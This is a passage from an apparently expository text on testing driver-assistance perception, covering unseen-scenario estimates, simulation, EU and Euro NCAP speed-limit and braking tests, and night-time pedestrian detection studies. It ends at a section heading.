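The aim is to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers can deal with a known one by improving the system or by excluding its conditions, such as dusk, from the function's operating domain. They have to find an unknown one first. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 recommends searching for these by exploring real roads and testing a fleet over a long period. Under ISO 34502, testers can also vary the properties of known hazardous scenarios to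 look for similar ones.

Whether a driver assistance system's behaviour counts as hazardous depends partly on an assumption about people. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the analysis excludes a hazardous behaviour if people can generally control every hazard that results from it, or if none of those hazards causes harm. An analyst might class a missed stop sign as controllable because an attentive driver would brake. If the driver has stopped watching the road, the same miss by the same perception system is hazardous.

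The standard also requires evidence that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low. Nobody can list those scenarios, but a tester can estimate how often drivers will encounter a new scenario.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised an estimate for this kind of problem. If *N* is the number of encounters so far and *N*₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once, then

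chance that the next encounter is of a new type ≈ *N*₁/*N*

Suppose a test fleet records 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, which are then sorted into types, and 40 types occur exactly once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

To see why, imagine removing one encounter from the record and asking whether its type would be new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999. It would be new only if the type occurred once in the full record, which is true of 40 of the 10,000 encounters, or 0.4%. If another 15 types occurred exactly twice, a common approximation gives this estimate a 95% range of about 0.24% to 0.56%.

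The system may handle a new type safely. One way to estimate the risk is to check how often the system failed the first time each known type came up. If it missed the pedestrian in 3% of those first encounters, new types would cause a miss in about 0.4% × 3% of all encounters, or one in 8,300. This may be too optimistic, because the types that have not appeared yet are probably rarer than the ones that have, and the training data may contain even fewer examples of them. The most cautious assumption is that the system misses the pedestrian in every encounter of a new type, which gives one miss in 250 encounters.

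The estimate depends heavily on how the tester defines a type. If a type is only a direction of crossing combined with day, dusk or night, every type will soon have occurred hundreds of times, and the estimate is zero. If the tester also distinguishes clothing, weather, street layout and what the pedestrian is carrying, perhaps 3,000 of the same 10,000 encounters will be the only one of their type, and the estimate is 30%. If every difference counts, no two encounters are of the same type, and the estimate is 100%. A useful definition groups encounters that are about equally hard for the system, but nobody knows these groups in advance for a trained network. The tester should at least choose the definition before counting and report the estimate for a coarser and a finer one.

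Like a failure rate per mile, the estimate holds only for the mix of roads and conditions in which the fleet recorded the encounters.

### Simulated images and simulated errors

A simulator can run thousands of scenarios overnight without endangering anyone. For perception, the tester has to choose how much of the system to simulate.

One option is to render sensor data, such as camera images, and feed it to the car's real network, as in the NIST study of stop signs. This tests detection itself, so it can reveal that fog or a parked ambulance prevents the network from detecting a sign, but the results are reliable only as far as the images resemble real ones. The network might fail on a texture that no real street contains, or detect a rendered pedestrian only because its edges are sharper than those of a real one filmed in poor light from a moving car.

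The other option is a perception error model, which skips the images. The simulator knows where every object is, and the model corrupts that information before passing it on:

perceived world = true world + error

The error may remove a pedestrian for a second, move a car half a metre to the left or add an object that does not exist. Inserting such errors takes far less computing than rendering and tests how the rest of the car responds. In the concrete dusk scenario, the car has 1.6 seconds to detect the pedestrian and build up brake pressure. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to build up pressure, a simulation with gradually longer delays would show that the car hits the pedestrian once detection takes more than about 1.3 seconds. The simulation could not show how often the real network takes that long, so the tester has to measure the network's errors on real recordings.

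The measurements must include how errors depend on the object's distance and size, what hides it, and what happened in the previous frames. At 30 frames a second, a delay of 1.3 seconds means about 40 difficult frames in a row. A real network's missed frames tend to cluster, so a model that misses frames at random would produce such delays far too rarely. *The missing link* (2021) therefore looks for sequences of errors that cause a crash in a given scenario, such as errors about an oncoming car while the test car waits to turn left.

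Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested six kinds of error on simulated driverless cars crossing a junction without traffic lights. They ran 8,695 simulations without added errors and 9,661 with them. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and a drift in the angle at which objects appeared all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A linear drift in position brought the cars closer to other vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions. The study covers one type of junction and does not estimate how often a real detector makes these errors, so its results can't be used to estimate a car's overall collision risk. Nascimento and colleagues also point out that some earlier error models start from real objects and so may not produce phantom ones, which testers need in order to study phantom braking.

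The NIST study assesses only qualitatively how well simulated detection matches real detection. To measure the gap, a tester can film real encounters, rebuild each one in the simulator and run the same network on both versions. Suppose the network detects the pedestrian in time in 180 of 200 real encounters (90%) and in 192 of the simulated versions (96%). If it succeeds in both versions of 177 encounters and fails in both versions of five, the simulator has reproduced only five of the 20 real misses. The overall rates are close enough to hide this, and an engineer who used the simulator to look for failures would overlook the other 15.

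### A method from October 2026

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assessment for driverless cars that combines a list of scenarios, called the Behavioral Competency Test, with a traffic simulation, called the Driving Intelligence Test. An outside tester can run both without access to the car's software.

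The competency test takes its parameter ranges from recorded human driving. For a car that cuts in, the team used 11,701 recorded cases and graded each combination of distance and relative speed by how hard the test car must brake to avoid a collision. They left out cases that need hardly any response and cases where no driver could avoid a crash, and sampled the hard remaining cases most densely. Each case runs three times, and the car fails the whole competency if it collides once.

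Three successful runs alone would rule out only failure rates above 63%. To conclude more, Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and they define "similar" more narrowly for harder cases. This assumption is reasonable for braking, because a slightly larger gap makes the task slightly easier. It is less convincing for perception, since scores in the NIST study sometimes fell as the car approached the sign. DGITM similarly suggests that a system that handles the most extreme scenario in a family will also handle the milder ones, such as those with better visibility. But a camera may do worse at dusk with the headlights off than on a darker street with them on, so the tester may not know which scenario is the most extreme.

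In the traffic simulation, the car drives complete laps among vehicles whose drivers make human-like errors. The simulator makes dangerous manoeuvres more common than they really are, then corrects the crash rate for this. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware passed 6 of 14 competencies. It hit no pedestrians at marked crossings, but collided with 79% of those who crossed elsewhere. In the traffic simulation, it crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The laps also exposed a fault that was not on the list. When another car entered a small roundabout at a particular relative position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers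 reported it.

These results don't measure detection, because Autoware received the true position of every object. The 79% therefore shows that a car can hit most of the pedestrians in a scenario even with perfect perception, so a failed test of a whole car is weak evidence that the network failed to detect a pedestrian.

The team also ran a small track test in which a driver-assistance system, Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5, had to use its own sensors. The Tesla travelled at about 20 mph while a dummy car turned left across its path in five cases and a child dummy crossed the road in the other five. It passed all ten. Liu and colleagues present these cases as a demonstration of the method. Even if the ten were independent draws from one kind of situation, they would rule out only failure rates above 26%.

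The study's 14 competencies include the collision types that make up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county. Those types are defined by how the vehicles or pedestrians collided, so the percentage does not measure coverage of light, weather or clothing. The study's stated operating domain is daytime in sunny or cloudy weather, which excludes the pedestrian at dusk.

### Scenarios or road miles

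The best argument for scenario testing is that it can produce rare encounters on demand. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van at dusk once in 100,000 kilometres, collecting 300 such encounters on the road would take about 30 million kilometres, and a software update would mean starting again. On a track, 300 runs of ten minutes take 50 hours, the pedestrian is a dummy, and the tester can repeat the same runs with the next version or another manufacturer's car. If the system fails, engineers can change one factor at a time to find the cause. Menzel and colleagues argue that proving safety by distance driven is not economically acceptable for higher levels of automation. They describe it as the normal method for driver assistance, but frequent updates now make it expensive there too.

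A scenario list can contain only what somebody thought of or recorded, but a trained network can fail because of details that nobody would think to write down. The test also replaces the real pedestrian with a dummy or a drawing. A developer who knows the list can train the network on it, and the pass rate then rises much faster than reliability on the road. DGITM, which favours scenario methods, warns that a safe response to every scenario on a regulator's list does not demonstrate that a system is safe. It considers such a list better for exposing omissions, because a manufacturer that never considered a listed scenario within the system's operating domain has probably not considered everything foreseeable.

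The objection rules out using a pass rate as a failure rate. It matters much less when engineers already suspect a particular weakness, because a few hundred controlled runs are then better evidence than millions of ordinary kilometres. Testers can estimate an overall rate by measuring the chance of a miss in each scenario in controlled tests and weighting it by the scenario's share of encounters in recorded driving. In the example with 100 scenarios, this would account for 809 of the 909 misses per million encounters. The other 100 occur in situations not on the list, and estimating them still requires driving on real roads.

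## Official and consumer tests of braking and sign recognition

In the European Union, an authority must approve each new type of car before it goes on sale. Consumer organisations then test many models again and award them points or stars. Both use published tests with fixed pass marks. The tests are scenario lists like the ones above, with the advantage that every manufacturer faces the same list. A pass shows that one car, with one version of its software, met the criterion under the test conditions. How far that result applies to other signs, pedestrians and roads depends on what the test counts and what it leaves out.

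### The EU's test of speed-limit recognition

Intelligent speed assistance shows the driver the current speed limit and either warns the driver or holds the car back when it exceeds the limit. According to the European Commission (2021), it has been compulsory for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. The annexes to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (European Commission, 2021) set out the tests. The consolidated text of September 2023 contains one amendment, and the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) listed no others in April 2025, when it published a decision adding Iceland's signs.

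Annex II lists each country's signs and the limit the system should adopt for each class of vehicle. Explicit signs show a number, while implicit signs change the limit without showing one or show a number crossed out. For a car, the sign for the start of a motorway means 120 km/h in Belgium, 130 in Czechia and 140 in Bulgaria. The Belgian sign for an urban area means 50, but the system may adopt 30 if it can tell which region it is in. The display can therefore be wrong even when the network recognises an implicit sign correctly, if the software applies the wrong country's rule.

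A technical service (the laboratory that tests for the authority) chooses at least three different explicit signs, including an electronic one, and places them where the car's map does not have them. The display must show the right number within two seconds of passing each sign, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres. The signs must be clean, undamaged and in clear view for at least one second, without dazzling sun, fog, heavy rain or snow. Documents from the manufacturer are enough for the other explicit signs in the catalogue.

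Three correct readings are far too few to establish a failure rate, so the test shows only whether the system can do the task at all. That is a sensible check because the aim is to ensure that the system recognises temporary roadworks signs, which a map may not contain. The test for implicit signs also uses at least three signs, but the manufacturer may ask to use existing ones and demonstrate the result in the road test.

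The road test covers 400 km, or as little as 300 if the score has settled. Town streets, country roads and motorways must each make up at least 25% of the route, and at least 15% must be in darkness. The score is

share correct = distance with the correct limit / distance counted

The system has to give the correct speed limit for 90% of the total distance and 80% of the distance on each type of road. It can therefore be wrong for 40 km in 400, and errors on short stretches count for less than errors on long ones. Suppose 100 km of town driving consists of 40 stretches of 2 km and 40 of 500 metres, each with its own limit. A system that gets every long stretch right and every short one wrong scores 80%, which meets the threshold for that type of road, even though it is wrong on half the stretches.

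### What the score leaves out

The distance counted excludes stretches where the relevant sign is partly hidden, turned the wrong way, missing or ambiguous. It also excludes stretches where the sign has complicated conditions, for example on the time of day or the lane, or where the rules changed in the previous 12 months. The laboratory can agree to ignore a false detection if the object looked very much like a real sign.

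The manufacturer can ask for correct results on excluded stretches to count. Suppose 360 km of a 400 km route count and the system is right for 322 of them. It scores 89.4% and fails. If it was also right for 25 of the 40 excluded kilometres, and the laboratory adds only those 25 to both totals, the score becomes 347/385, or 90.1%, and the system passes, although it was right for 86.8% of the whole route.

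Some limits also depend on the weather, the time of day or whether the car is towing a trailer. A system that cannot take these into account may assume the most common case without losing points, so it can display the dry-weather limit in rain.

The European Commission justifies this leniency by describing speed assistance as a "best-effort" aid, with the driver always responsible for obeying the limit. It also did not want to require more than an average human driver can work out from the signs. That is a fair standard for approving a product, but it means the 90% applies only to the easier part of the road network. Drivers who don't know a road can also need help where a sign is hidden.

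Maps make the score harder to interpret as evidence about perception. The Commission considers a combination of camera, satellite positioning and up-to-date maps the most reliable design. On a road with permanent signs, a good map can supply the right limit even if the camera misses every sign. The road test therefore measures the whole system, and only the few unmapped signs test the camera separately.

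Real explicit signs are supposed to take precedence over the map, but the software relies on the camera to identify them. If the camera mistakes a sticker on a lorry for a speed limit sign, the software can follow the same rule and replace a correct limit from the map with a wrong one.

Maps also go out of date. Manufacturers have to offer free map updates at least once a year until the car is seven years old, and may charge a reasonable fee after that. They must maintain the required reliability for at least 14 years. A car whose owner stops installing the updates may fall below 90% much sooner, even if its camera and network stay the same.

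### Three cars on British roads

Thatcham Research, a British organisation that assesses cars for insurers, measured how accurately an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y displayed the speed limit. Auto Express's *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports that the tests covered a little over 4,500 miles in more than three weeks, on a wide variety of roads. Thatcham scored each car by distance, as the EU does, and also by event, checking whether the display was correct each time the limit changed.

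| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by event |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

All three cars showed the correct limit for more than 90% of the distance, but the MG was wrong at about one limit change in four. Its display was wrong for less than 9% of the distance, although the Auto Express headline suggests it was wrong a quarter of the time. Many errors must have been short. Dividing the share of distance that was wrong by the share of changes that were wrong gives the rough length of an average error as a fraction of the average distance between changes. This was about a third for the MG and a sixth or less for the other two.

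The event score is more useful to a driver, who needs the display most when the limit has just changed. It also comes closer to counting failures per encounter. The distance score adds important information, because a wrong limit that lasts for 5 km does more harm than one the system corrects after 100 metres.

The types of error differed too. Thatcham's engineer Yousif Al-Ani told Auto Express that the Tesla had trouble with LED signs and in the countryside, where its map data was poorer. Its errors were usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW made fewer but larger errors. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that all three cars displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Software could reject such readings without any improvement in the network. If adaptive cruise control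 follows the displayed limit, these errors can make the car brake or accelerate sharply.

Neither account gives the number of speed-limit changes. If each car encountered 500, the margin of error for the MG would be about four percentage points, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain the differences between the cars. The results would still apply only to one car of each model, on British roads, with the software and maps available at the time.

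Thatcham also argues, plausibly, that errors lead drivers to switch the function off. Manufacturers have had to supply figures on how much driving takes place with the system on and off. Those figures could show how often drivers switch it off, but not whether wrong limits were the reason.

Earlier road observations in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) found similar errors. A BMW displayed 80 mph in a 30 mph urban area. It was the only one of three cars that could recognise fixed stop and give-way signs, but it failed to identify a stop sign held by a school crossing guard, a weakness that a test of fixed signs alone would have missed. In almost half the cases it also classified the guard as a small stationary vehicle.

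A production car's display can show a new speed limit well after the camera has detected the sign. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that the tested models with speed-limit recognition updated the display only when the car was halfway past the sign. The delay is deliberate, since the new limit starts at the sign, but it means that someone testing from the driver's seat cannot distinguish a system that recognised the sign at 80 metres from one that recognised it at 10 metres.

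### Ninety correct signs out of 100

Suppose a tester drives past 100 speed-limit signs and the car displays 90 of them correctly. The 95% confidence interval for the car's true accuracy is roughly 82% to 95%. A car with a true accuracy of 82% would get 90 or more right in only about one test in 40, and a car with 95% would get 90 or fewer right about as rarely. With 900 correct signs out of 1,000, the interval would narrow to about 88% to 92%.

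A pass mark of 90 signs out of 100 separates good and poor systems only roughly. A car with a true accuracy of 85% would pass about one time in ten, and one with exactly 90% would fail about four times in ten. A car with a true accuracy of 95% would almost always pass. If one car read 90 signs correctly and another read 83, the difference could easily be chance.

The EU's 400 km test is a smaller sample than its distance suggests, because one misread sign can make the next 10 km wrong. The number of speed limit changes is a better measure of sample size, and it may be quite small on a route with long motorway sections.

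The interval also doesn't show whether the route was representative. Suppose the 100 signs were 80 ordinary ones, of which the car read 76 correctly (95%), and 20 electronic ones, of which it read 14 correctly (70%). On a road where half the signs are electronic, the same car would read about 82.5% of them all correctly.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that publishes safety ratings for new cars, states in its protocol for lorries that its speed-assistance test is not intended to provide statistically significant evidence of effectiveness.

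### Euro NCAP's road test

In 2026 Euro NCAP began to check the accuracy of speed-limit information on public roads instead of only on the test track. ETSC, which represents European road-safety groups, welcomed the change in *Euro NCAP* (2026). Version 1.2 of Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (July 2026), the current version, requires a route of at least 2,000 km through three to five countries. At least 20% of the distance must be in each country, and at least 10% of the total must be driven after sunset. Euro NCAP chooses the route, whereas the route for the EU's test is agreed with the manufacturer.

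The protocol scores both distance and events. An event is a change in either the legal limit or the displayed limit, so a false detection that changes the display counts against the car even where there is no sign. A car also gets credit the first time it correctly ignores a sign that applies only in snow or to other vehicles. The display must change no more than about two seconds before or after the legal limit does.

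To earn points for distance, the car must have the speed limit right for more than 80% of the distance driven. The threshold for events is also 80%, less an allowance of 10%. The distance threshold is lower than the EU's 90%, but the distance score covers all kinds of speed limit, including some that the EU test can leave out. The event score covers only the kinds that the manufacturer claims to support.

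Motorways make up at least 60% of the route and town streets only 5% to 10%. If motorways made up exactly 60%, a car that was always right on them and right for only half the distance elsewhere would score 80%, just below the score needed for the two distance points. The same car would easily fail the EU's separate minimum for each type of road. If the allowance lowers the event threshold to 70%, all three of Thatcham's cars would have passed on their British results. Al-Ani would prefer a minimum of 90% by event, which only the BMW reached.

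Accuracy by distance and by event is worth four of the 40 points for vehicle assistance. Many of the others are for local hazard warnings, speed control, adaptive cruise control and steering, so a car can score well overall despite poor sign recognition. For example, Euro NCAP found that the MG ZS Hybrid responded to avoid or soften a collision in every adaptive-cruise-control scenario. It also said the car's speed-limit function combines a map and a camera and handles fixed, variable and temporary signs. That describes the design, and Thatcham's result for an MG ZS, possibly a different variant, shows that such a description is a poor guide to accuracy.

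### Braking for dummies

Emergency braking is too dangerous to test on public roads, so the tests take place on a track with soft targets. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) defines 21 types of collision: seven with cars, four with motorcyclists, five with cyclists and five with pedestrians. The targets include dummies of a car, a cyclist, a motorcyclist, and adult and child pedestrians with moving limbs, all built to the ISO 19206 series of standards. In one pedestrian scenario an adult walks out from the near side, and in another a child runs out from behind parked vehicles.

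The tests have three levels of difficulty. The standard range contains the most basic and controlled version of each scenario. The extended range varies only the speeds and the point of impact. Robustness layers add complications to test whether the system works outside the basic layout. In scenarios where the car turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle, the car travels at 10 to 25 km/h and the oncoming vehicle at 30, 45 or 60 km/h.

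Manufacturers claim a level of performance across the robustness layers, and the laboratory checks it. The layouts for these checks are in Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), which describes 26 for frontal collisions. They include:

- a pedestrian who walks at 8 km/h, or starts 3 metres from the point of impact instead of 4;
- a dark SUV parked behind the pedestrian's path, which reduces the contrast;
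- a second pedestrian, a rubbish bin, bollards, bicycles or a pole in front of the path;
- a child who steps out between two parked vehicles, or from behind vehicles parked in a different order;
- a pedestrian at night, under street lights, in front of an oncoming car with its headlights on.

These are good tests of perception because each one interferes with a particular step. A pole can interrupt the tracking of a pedestrian, and a second person can cause the software to link boxes from two different people. The shorter start reduces the time available, since a pedestrian moving at 5 km/h covers 4 metres in about 2.9 seconds and 3 metres in about 2.2. If the tracker needs most of a second to confirm an object, losing those 0.7 seconds may determine whether the car stops.

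The 26 layouts cover only a small part of the variety of real streets. None specifies rain, fog or low sun, and the only glare comes from headlights. The dummies are standardised, so they vary much less than people on the road in build, posture and clothing, including reflective strips.

In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks in the United States. The original compliance date was September 2029. Vehicles must avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 mph, and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes must also act automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.

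Avoiding all contact is a demanding criterion for a system that fails at random, because even a car that avoids contact in 99% of runs would probably hit the target at least once in 100 runs. A manufacturer that wants to be confident of passing whenever the regulator tests a car needs a failure rate much lower than 1%. Lowering the detection threshold would help, but it would also cause more false braking.

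### Thirty-six cars and 15 hazards

In July 2025 the Chinese car website Dongchedi published a test of driver assistance that was closer to real traffic than to a standard track procedure. It involved 36 cars and 15 hazard scenarios, and reports put the number of crashes at 216. The motorway part had six scenarios, which for 36 cars makes exactly 216 runs, so the figure may count runs rather than crashes.

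The main objections to the test concern repeatability and control. If a lorry pulls out half a second later for one car than for another, the two cars have faced different tests. Even with perfect control, one run of each scenario is not enough to rank the cars. If two identical cars each avoided a crash half the time, their crash counts after 15 scenarios would differ by three or more about 36% of the time, and viewers would probably conclude that one car was better.

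The objections matter less for individual failures, since one genuine crash shows that a failure is possible. To find out how often the failure happens and why, the testers would need to repeat the scenario and publish each run's speeds, distances and timing along with the video.

### Tuning to the test

A manufacturer that knows the test can buy the same dummies, film them on a similar track and add the images to the training data. It can also adjust the tracker to confirm an object quickly at the test speeds. This is not necessarily dishonest, since engineers need a target. But the network may learn features of the dummy and the track that do not carry over to people on a street.

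Tuning to a test can also improve safety. If Euro NCAP adds bollards and parked bicycles to its tests, and manufacturers respond by collecting thousands of images of pedestrians behind them, drivers benefit. How much they benefit depends on how far the improvement extends beyond the published layouts.

A tester can check whether a manufacturer has tuned a car to the known scenarios by also running scenarios the manufacturer has not seen. Suppose a car passes all 20 runs of the known scenarios and 14 of 20 hidden ones. If both sets were equally hard for it, the chance that all six failures would fall in the hidden set is about 1%. The tester still has to show that the hidden scenarios are not harder, and can do this by running both sets with several cars, including some developed before the known test existed. If the older cars do equally well on both sets, tuning is the more likely explanation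 for the first car's failures.

Random checks are a cheaper defence. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car passes all 26 of Euro NCAP's robustness layouts, but the car fails five of them. If the laboratory picks six layouts at random, it has a 76% chance of including at least one of the five. The full list can be public, but the manufacturer must not know the selection in advance, because it could then make sure that the car passes those six.

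A public list still limits what the check can find. Euro NCAP's bulletin fixes most dimensions and varies some only slightly, such as a pole 1.0 to 1.5 metres from the pedestrian's path, so a developer can rebuild every layout. Varying the background, clothing and light without disclosing the values would test a trained network better, but manufacturers could reasonably complain if one car faced harder conditions than its rival. A fair compromise is to publish the range of every parameter, draw the values at random after the manufacturer has submitted the car, and use the same values for all cars in that round.

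The EU's sign test has some protection of this kind. The laboratory chooses the explicit signs and keeps their positions out of the car's map. The European Commission allows systems that use machine learning extra driving before the test so that they can adapt, but not on any part of the test route. But the manufacturer helps to agree the outline of that route, so it can check the maps and signs along the likely roads beforehand. Euro NCAP chooses its own route, which makes such checks harder.

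Repeating a test helps to find intermittent failures. If a car misses the pedestrian in one run out of five, ten runs of the same layout have an 89% chance of showing at least one miss. They will not reveal a failure that occurs only beside a dark SUV if the layout doesn't include one. A tester with 100 runs available might therefore run 60 different layouts once each, then use the other 40 runs to repeat the layouts in which the car braked latest, because those are the most likely to include near failures.

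Each of these results applies only to the software that the laboratory tested. When EU authorities later check approved cars, they use the most recent available update, which helps them catch a version that performs worse. Between these checks, evidence about a new version has to come from the manufacturer's own tests or from cars in use, for instance through the in-service reporting that UN Regulation No. 171 requires.

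## Edge cases and how they are tested

An edge case is a situation in which a system is unusually likely to fail, whether or not the situation is rare. If a system misses 0.1% of pedestrians overall but 5% of those under umbrellas, pedestrians under umbrellas are an edge case for it, even in a city where it rains every other day. Official tests can miss edge cases. For example, a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian in a reflective jacket can still do well in an official braking test if the test dummy never wears one.

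### Four examples

People also use "edge case" for events that are rare on the road, for inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution inputs), and for inputs that somebody has altered to deceive a network (adversarial inputs). Any of these may be an edge case, but none has to be, and only a test of the system can show whether it is likely to fail on them.

| Example | Rare? | Unlike the training data? | Altered to deceive? | Edge case? |
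|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in reflective clothing at night | Not near roadworks | Depends on the manufacturer's images | No | For some cars, as tests below show |
| Stop sign printed on an advertisement | Fairly | The sign itself is not | No | If the system treats it as a real sign |
| Overturned lorry across the road | Very | Probably | No | If the system reports no obstacle |
| Stop sign with stickers | Not in many cities | Slightly | Only if someone designed the stickers for this purpose | If the system misses the sign |

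A driver assistance system can fail on a familiar input and respond correctly to an unfamiliar one. The network recognises a road sign printed in an advertisement because it looks exactly like the training examples. To reject it, the system needs other information, such as the sign's size, its height above the road or a map. The network may give an overturned lorry a low score for "lorry" because it was trained only on upright ones, but a system that brakes for any large solid object will still stop.

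Whether something is an edge case also depends on the system, so the edge cases one manufacturer lists are only possible edge cases for another manufacturer's cars.

### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, found an edge case in high-visibility clothing. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 model-year small SUVs: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each drove at 40 km/h in the dark toward an adult dummy on a crossing.

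The dummy wore white clothes, plain black clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective jacket or reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crossing was unlit or lit at 10 lux or 20 lux (the level the US government recommends), and the dummy crossed from either side. Two more conditions used high beams and black clothing, for a total of 26 conditions. Each car had up to three runs in each condition, but testing stopped early if two runs in a row gave a clear result.

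The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs. The Honda hit it in 84% of 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of 59 and the Subaru in 2% of 53, which is a single run. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed with low beams:

| Car | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
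| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Subaru stopped in time in every run except one with strips and 10 lux, and even then it slowed by more than 80%.

The strips gave the clearest result, as neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for them at any level of lighting. Each car had about two runs per condition, so there were roughly 12 runs with strips. If the runs were independent, 12 failures in 12 would rule out a failure probability below about 78%. On the unlit road, the Honda did not slow for any outfit, so darkness alone could explain its failures there. But at 20 lux it slowed by 39% for black clothing and not at all for strips, which suggests that the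 strips themselves caused the failure.

The jacket had mixed effects. On the unlit road, the Mazda slowed by 53% with the jacket instead of 30%, but at 20 lux it did better with the dummy in plain black. "Reflective clothing" is therefore too broad a description of the edge case, and a tester has to specify the garment, the lighting and the car.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected the strips as separate pieces instead of a human figure, but they could not confirm this from outside the car. All three systems used cameras and two also used radar, so at least one of the two cars that failed did so despite having radar.

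The standard IIHS test did not cover this condition, because its dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Under the night ratings that IIHS used before 2024, the CR-V was "advanced" and the Forester "superior", the top rating, while the CX-5 was unrated. According to IIHS's *Front crash prevention*, points depend on average speed reductions over three runs at each speed in each scenario, with both low and high beams at night. This procedure can measure a car's response to one outfit quite well, but it doesn't measure the response to others. Kidd and Spivey also warn that standard dummies may encourage manufacturers to design their detection too narrowly, and ask testing organisations to vary the clothing.

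The shares of runs that ended in a collision are not failure rates for ordinary driving, because nearly all the runs used low beams and three of the four outfits are uncommon on a real street. Kidd and Spivey also point out that road workers wear strips on bright fluorescent material, which might preserve the human outline better than strips on black.

AAA (2025), the American motoring organisation, tested the high-visibility clothing worn by roadside-assistance workers (ANSI Class 3) with a 2024 Honda Accord, a 2025 Toyota Camry, a 2025 Chevrolet Malibu and a 2025 Tesla Model 3, again at 40 km/h. Carey reports in *Nighttime Safety Improved with Pedestrian Detection Effective Rates Rising* that the cars avoided the dummy in this clothing 95% of the time by day. At night, the effect of the clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Streetsblog USA (2025) reports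 that the Accord seemed to do worse when the dummy wore it. Bright material under the strips therefore does not solve the problem for every car.

Mazda said its engineers were already using the IIHS results to improve its systems, particularly for pedestrians at night, according to CarSifu's *Car safety tech has ‘blind spot’ for high-vis jackets, study suggests* (2025), a news agency report. Honda and Subaru had been asked for comment, but the report includes no reply from either. The Subaru's results suggest that the problem can be fixed, since it is a production car from the same year and coped with all four outfits.

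### Unusual objects and artificial fog

Kidd and Spivey were testing a specific suspicion about clothing. A developer without such a suspicion can run the network on a collection of images of unusual scenes, such as animals on the road, fallen cargo, strange vehicles or heavy snow. People label the objects, and the developer calculates recall as for any other collection.

The tester should score location and class separately. Suppose the network draws a box around 80 of 100 overturned lorries but labels only 30 of them "lorry". Recall is 30% if the label has to be correct and 80% if any label counts. The higher figure is more relevant to emergency braking if the car brakes for obstacles of every class. For road signs, the correct class is essential.

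The choice of test images can distort a comparison between detectors. Suppose detectors A and B each miss 10% of objects, independently. If a developer builds a test set from 100 objects that A missed, A scores 0% on it and B about 90%, although they are equally good. A fairer test set would include objects chosen without reference to any detector's output.

Real images of bad weather are often scarce, as they were for the Bayesian estimate of recall in fog. Synthetic corruption provides more data by adding fog, rain, blur, noise or darkness to ordinary labelled images, commonly at five levels of severity. Since each corrupted image shows the same scene as the original, any change in the result comes from the corruption.

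An average over the five levels can hide the most useful information. Suppose two detectors have these values for recall in increasingly dense fog:

| Detector | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 94% | 92% | 40% | 14% | 67% |
| B | 75% | 71% | 67% | 63% | 59% | 67% |

If 90% of foggy encounters are spread evenly over the first three levels and the rest over the last two, A finds 87% of objects in fog and B finds 70%. The sudden drop in A's detection rate after level 3 also indicates where its operating domain should end. The manufacturer could switch the function off in denser fog if the car can measure the fog's density.

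A severity level has no physical meaning until somebody connects it to something measurable. For fog, an object keeps roughly this share of its original contrast:

contrast = e^(−3*d*/*V*)

where *d* is its distance and *V* is the visibility, both in metres. With a visibility of 100 metres, a stop sign 53 metres away keeps about 20% of its contrast and a parked car 10 metres away keeps 74%. A filter that whitens the whole image equally makes the nearby car too hard to see or the distant sign too easy. The tester can check the simulation by comparing recall in artificial fog with recall in a smaller set of real images at the same visibility.

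Edge-case collections and image corruptions both test the network on single images, so they cannot show whether the tracker, the radar or the map would have compensated for the network's errors.

### Searching for failures in a simulator

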